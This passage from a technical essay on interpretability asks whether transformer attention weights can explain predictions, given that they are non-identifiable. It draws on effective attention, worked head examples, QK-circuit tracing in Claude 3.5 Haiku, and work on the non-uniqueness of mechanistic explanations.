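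Recomputing the norms without the value bias also shows whether the bias affects the ranking. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for sinks among tokens that have both a high attention weight and a short value vector. They warn that punctuation marks can attract a lot of attention and still carry information gathered from the preceding text, so a token's type isn't enough to identify it as a sink.

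| Pattern for a token | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High raw weight and removal effect, low effective weight and norm | The token is a sink. It adds little itself but holds down the contributions of the others. |
| High raw and effective weight, low norm | The value vector is short but linearly independent of the others, as often happens in short texts. |
| High effective weight, near-zero raw weight, norm and removal effect | The projection has moved weight to this token from others with related value vectors. The head took almost nothing from it. |
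| High raw weight and norm, low effective weight | The token contributes, but the projection has spread its weight over tokens with similar values, or the text is long. |
| High norm, low removal effect | The token contributes, but the other tokens can supply nearly the same average without it. |

The comparison could also help settle whether the link between "make" and the distant "them" in Brunner and colleagues' example is real. If the norm and the removal effect are both substantial, the head did use the distant word, and the link was merely hard to see in the raw map because the weights on special tokens and neighbors were larger.

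## Deciding what the result means for explanations based on attention

Non-identifiability limits what one can infer from a head's output, but the raw weights still show which tokens the head selected, because software can record them directly. Whether attention explains a prediction therefore depends on what one is claiming, which may be that the head selected certain tokens, that each token added a certain amount to the output, or that the output would have been different if something had changed. Effective attention helps only with part of the last claim.

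### From non-identifiability to "attention does not explain"

Brunner and colleagues put the argument cautiously: if attention is not identifiable, explanations based on it "may be unwarranted". Written out in full, it runs:

1. Attention weights can support an explanation of an output only if the output determines them uniquely.
2. When a text has more than d_v + 1 tokens, a head's output does not determine its weights uniquely.
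3. So for such texts, explanations based on attention weights may be unwarranted.

The second premise is the theorem, but the first is a view about what explanations require. Naim and Asher complain that Brunner and colleagues never defend this view. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that predictions are interpretable and replicable only if the weights are identifiable. The point about replication is weak, because a trained model computes the same weights, apart from rounding, each time it processes the same text. A model retrained from a different starting point may compute other weights, but its value vectors will usually differ too, and the theorem compares only weights applied to the same value vectors.

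Naim and Asher offer a fuller defense. On their definition, a factor faithfully explains a prediction if the factor is present and the prediction would have been different without it. This gives a counterfactual form of the argument:

1. Attention weights explain a prediction only if different weights would have led to a different prediction.
2. When the weights are non-identifiable, infinitely many other weights lead to the same prediction.
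3. So non-identifiable weights do not explain the prediction.

The first premise is a problem because it doesn't specify which different weights it covers. Naim and Asher themselves note that a counterfactual needs some measure of which cases count as similar. Non-identifiability shows that some changes to the weights leave the output the same, but the counterfactual may still hold for all the others. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, a row of attention weights can change in 127 independent directions while still summing to one. Only 63 of these directions preserve the output if the value vectors are as independent as possible, so a change chosen at random will almost always alter the output. A small change to the token's query, with the keys held fixed, usually alters it too.

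If the premise means that every possible change must alter the prediction, it is too strong for ordinary explanations. Heavy rain can explain a flood even though slightly different rain would have caused the same flood.

Naim and Asher's efficient attention satisfies the counterfactual at the level of the head's output, since different efficient weights would have meant a different output. But this holds only by construction and is close to a tautology, because one can calculate the efficient weights from the output and the values alone.

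They also compare a large set of alternative weights to causal overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient to produce the effect. Their example is a film review with several favorable passages, any one of which would be enough for a favorable classification. The comparison is imperfect because all the favorable passages are in the review, whereas the head computed only one row of weights.

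### Reading the weights instead of inferring them

The strongest reply to both forms is that researchers don't have to infer the weights from the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, points out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internal variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of brains or economies.

When a step gives the same result for many inputs, the input it actually received is still real. If a shop's till adds prices of 4 and 6 to get 10, a receipt listing those prices is correct even though 5 and 5 would have given the same total. The first premise of the cautious argument would also rule out explanations that almost everyone accepts. For example, a classifier labels many different reviews as positive, so the label doesn't determine the review, but a phrase in the review can still explain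 the label.

This reply assumes access to the model's internals. Someone who can only submit inputs and see answers does have to infer what happens inside. According to Konda, one can infer a property of a network's parameters from its input-output function only if every set of parameters with that function has the property. This limits safety arguments that use behavioral tests to support a claim about a model's internal computation. If two sets of parameters have the same function and the claim is true of only one, no behavioral test can establish the claim. Choosing the inputs can help when the function does determine the property, as in Sarangi and colleagues' method for recovering a head's weights.

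A defender of the original argument can accept that the weights are real but deny that they mattered. Suppose two unequal prices add up to 10, and someone says the total is 10 because the prices are unequal. Equal prices of 5 and 5 would have given the same total, so the inequality can't be the reason. On this view, a claim about what mattered for an output must still hold after changes that don't affect the output. If a head puts most of its weight on a separator, and a row of weights without that concentration gives the same output, then the concentration wasn't necessary for the output.

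### Three questions about one head

How far this reply applies depends on the question. The head with values 0, 1 and 2 and weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) outputs 0.6, and so does a head with the same values but weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The table lists the three tokens in order and is a worked example, not a published result.

| Question | Measure | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens did the head select? | Raw weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
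| What did each token add to the output? | Weight times value | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| How much would the output change if the head couldn't attend to the token? | Removal effect | 0.9, 0.1, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.27, 0.16 |
| Would other weights have given another output? | Effective weights | 0, 0.12, 0.24 | 0, 0.12, 0.24 |

Answering the first question requires the raw weights. The second head gave the middle token four times as much weight as the last, while the first head gave them equal weight. Other weights would produce the same output, but that is irrelevant because the question is about what the head did.

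Effective attention can't be used to answer this question because it depends only on the output and the values. The two heads have the same output and values, so their effective weights are identical even though they selected differently. Efficient attention has the same limitation, as does any other measure calculated from the output and values alone.

Even raw weights show which positions a head selected, not which words, because earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed most for about 30% of tokens. A late-layer head that attends to the position of "bank" may therefore be collecting information that came mostly from the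 surrounding words. Even so, a learned linear map recovered the original word for 93% of tokens in the last layer.

To answer the second question, one multiplies each value vector by its raw weight, as norm-based analysis does. The last token contributed most in the first head, and the middle token contributed most in the second. The contributions differ between the two sets of weights, and only their sum, 0.6, stays the same. The rejoinder's requirement that every claim about contributions hold for all weights with the same output is too strict here. Under that requirement, one could not say that the items in the shop added 4 and 6 to the bill.

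The answer to the third question depends on what is changed. If the head can no longer attend to a token, the removal effect gives the answer, and it differs between the two heads. If the weights change while the values stay fixed, effective attention gives the answer, because the output stays the same exactly when the effective weights do. For example, replacing the first head's weights with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would raise the output to 1 and change the effective weights to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The rejoinder is right in this second case, because a difference between two rows that disappears after projection could not have affected the output.

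### Swapping weights and values between runs

Two papers from 2026 test this kind of change in language models by copying parts of the attention computation from one run into another. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) compares runs in which a retrieved text supports a procedure, or skill, with runs in which the text conflicts with it. The experiment replaced the attention weights, the value vectors, or both in the conflicting run with those from the supportive run. Replacing the value vectors accounted for most of the effect.

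*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model combines the tokens that make up a single word. Copying the value vectors of the first token reproduced almost the whole effect of an early attention layer, while copying queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing.

These results don't show that attention weights are unimportant in general. If a head attends to the same tokens in both runs, swapping its weights can't change much, even if the head would fail without that pattern. The weights could also differ greatly, but only in their null component. To distinguish these explanations with effective attention, one would project both rows using the value vectors of the run that receives the new weights, then compare the distance between the rows before and after projection. A large distance before projection and a distance near zero after it would show that the difference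 was almost entirely in the null component.

The second paper also shows why results for single heads can't be added up. Copying the output of one head closed 17% of the gap between the runs, and copying two others together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% expected if their effects were independent.

### Token selection and information transfer in recent work

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, already treat selection and contribution as separate subjects. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of source tokens as "completely separable" from what information a head moves, and call the first the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. The non-identifiability theorem concerns how the weights combine with the values, so it does not limit explanations of how the queries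 and keys produced the weights.

In Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the missing explanation was usually on the query-key side. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An earlier method traced this answer to the model's attention to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues call this "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token and not another.

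Their method starts from features, which are directions in the token vectors that often correspond to recognizable concepts. An attention score is a dot product, so they can expand it into a sum of terms, each pairing a feature of the attending token with a feature of the attended token. For "Sally", the important heads appeared to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

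To measure what the heads then contributed, Kamath and colleagues calculate "head loadings". A loading is the raw attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn a feature at the source into a feature at the destination. One can therefore use it to answer the second question for a particular feature. Replacing the weights with others that give the same head output could change the loadings of individual source tokens, but not their total for any destination feature.

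To test the explanation, they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the "Sally" token, but not from its values, in the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They attribute the difference to later heads compensating for the loss. The removal effect in a single head therefore measures the change in that head's output, and the effect on the final prediction may be much smaller.

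The method explains scores more completely than it explains weights, because weights also depend on how the tokens compete in the softmax. Finding out why a head ignored a token still takes manual inspection.

Other recent work addresses the same question. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that earlier components write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among interpretable features and shows how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

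### Whether mechanistic explanations are unique

Explaining a whole behavior raises a separate identifiability problem, which reading off the weights doesn't solve. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability select a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

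They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement their steps. They tested whether changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

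This problem differs from non-identifiable attention. One can reject alternative attention weights because they differ from the weights the head computed. But Méloux and colleagues had every number in the network, and all the competing explanations fit those numbers. Likewise, knowing the raw attention weights of every head in a transformer would not guarantee a unique account of how the heads produce a behavior.

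The counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits can count as different when one merely adds a neuron that makes little difference. XOR also has only four input combinations, which provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations. Training the same network on more logic gates reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

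Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. It could be good enough if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. For attention, this would mean judging an explanation like the one for "Sally" by whether interventions based on it work, even if another explanation passes the same tests. Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites the result in arguing that agreement under interventions is necessary for a valid interpretation, but that the field also needs further theory.

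Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from large language models. Their largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contain 3,209 valid circuits, so the full network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any. They conclude that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.
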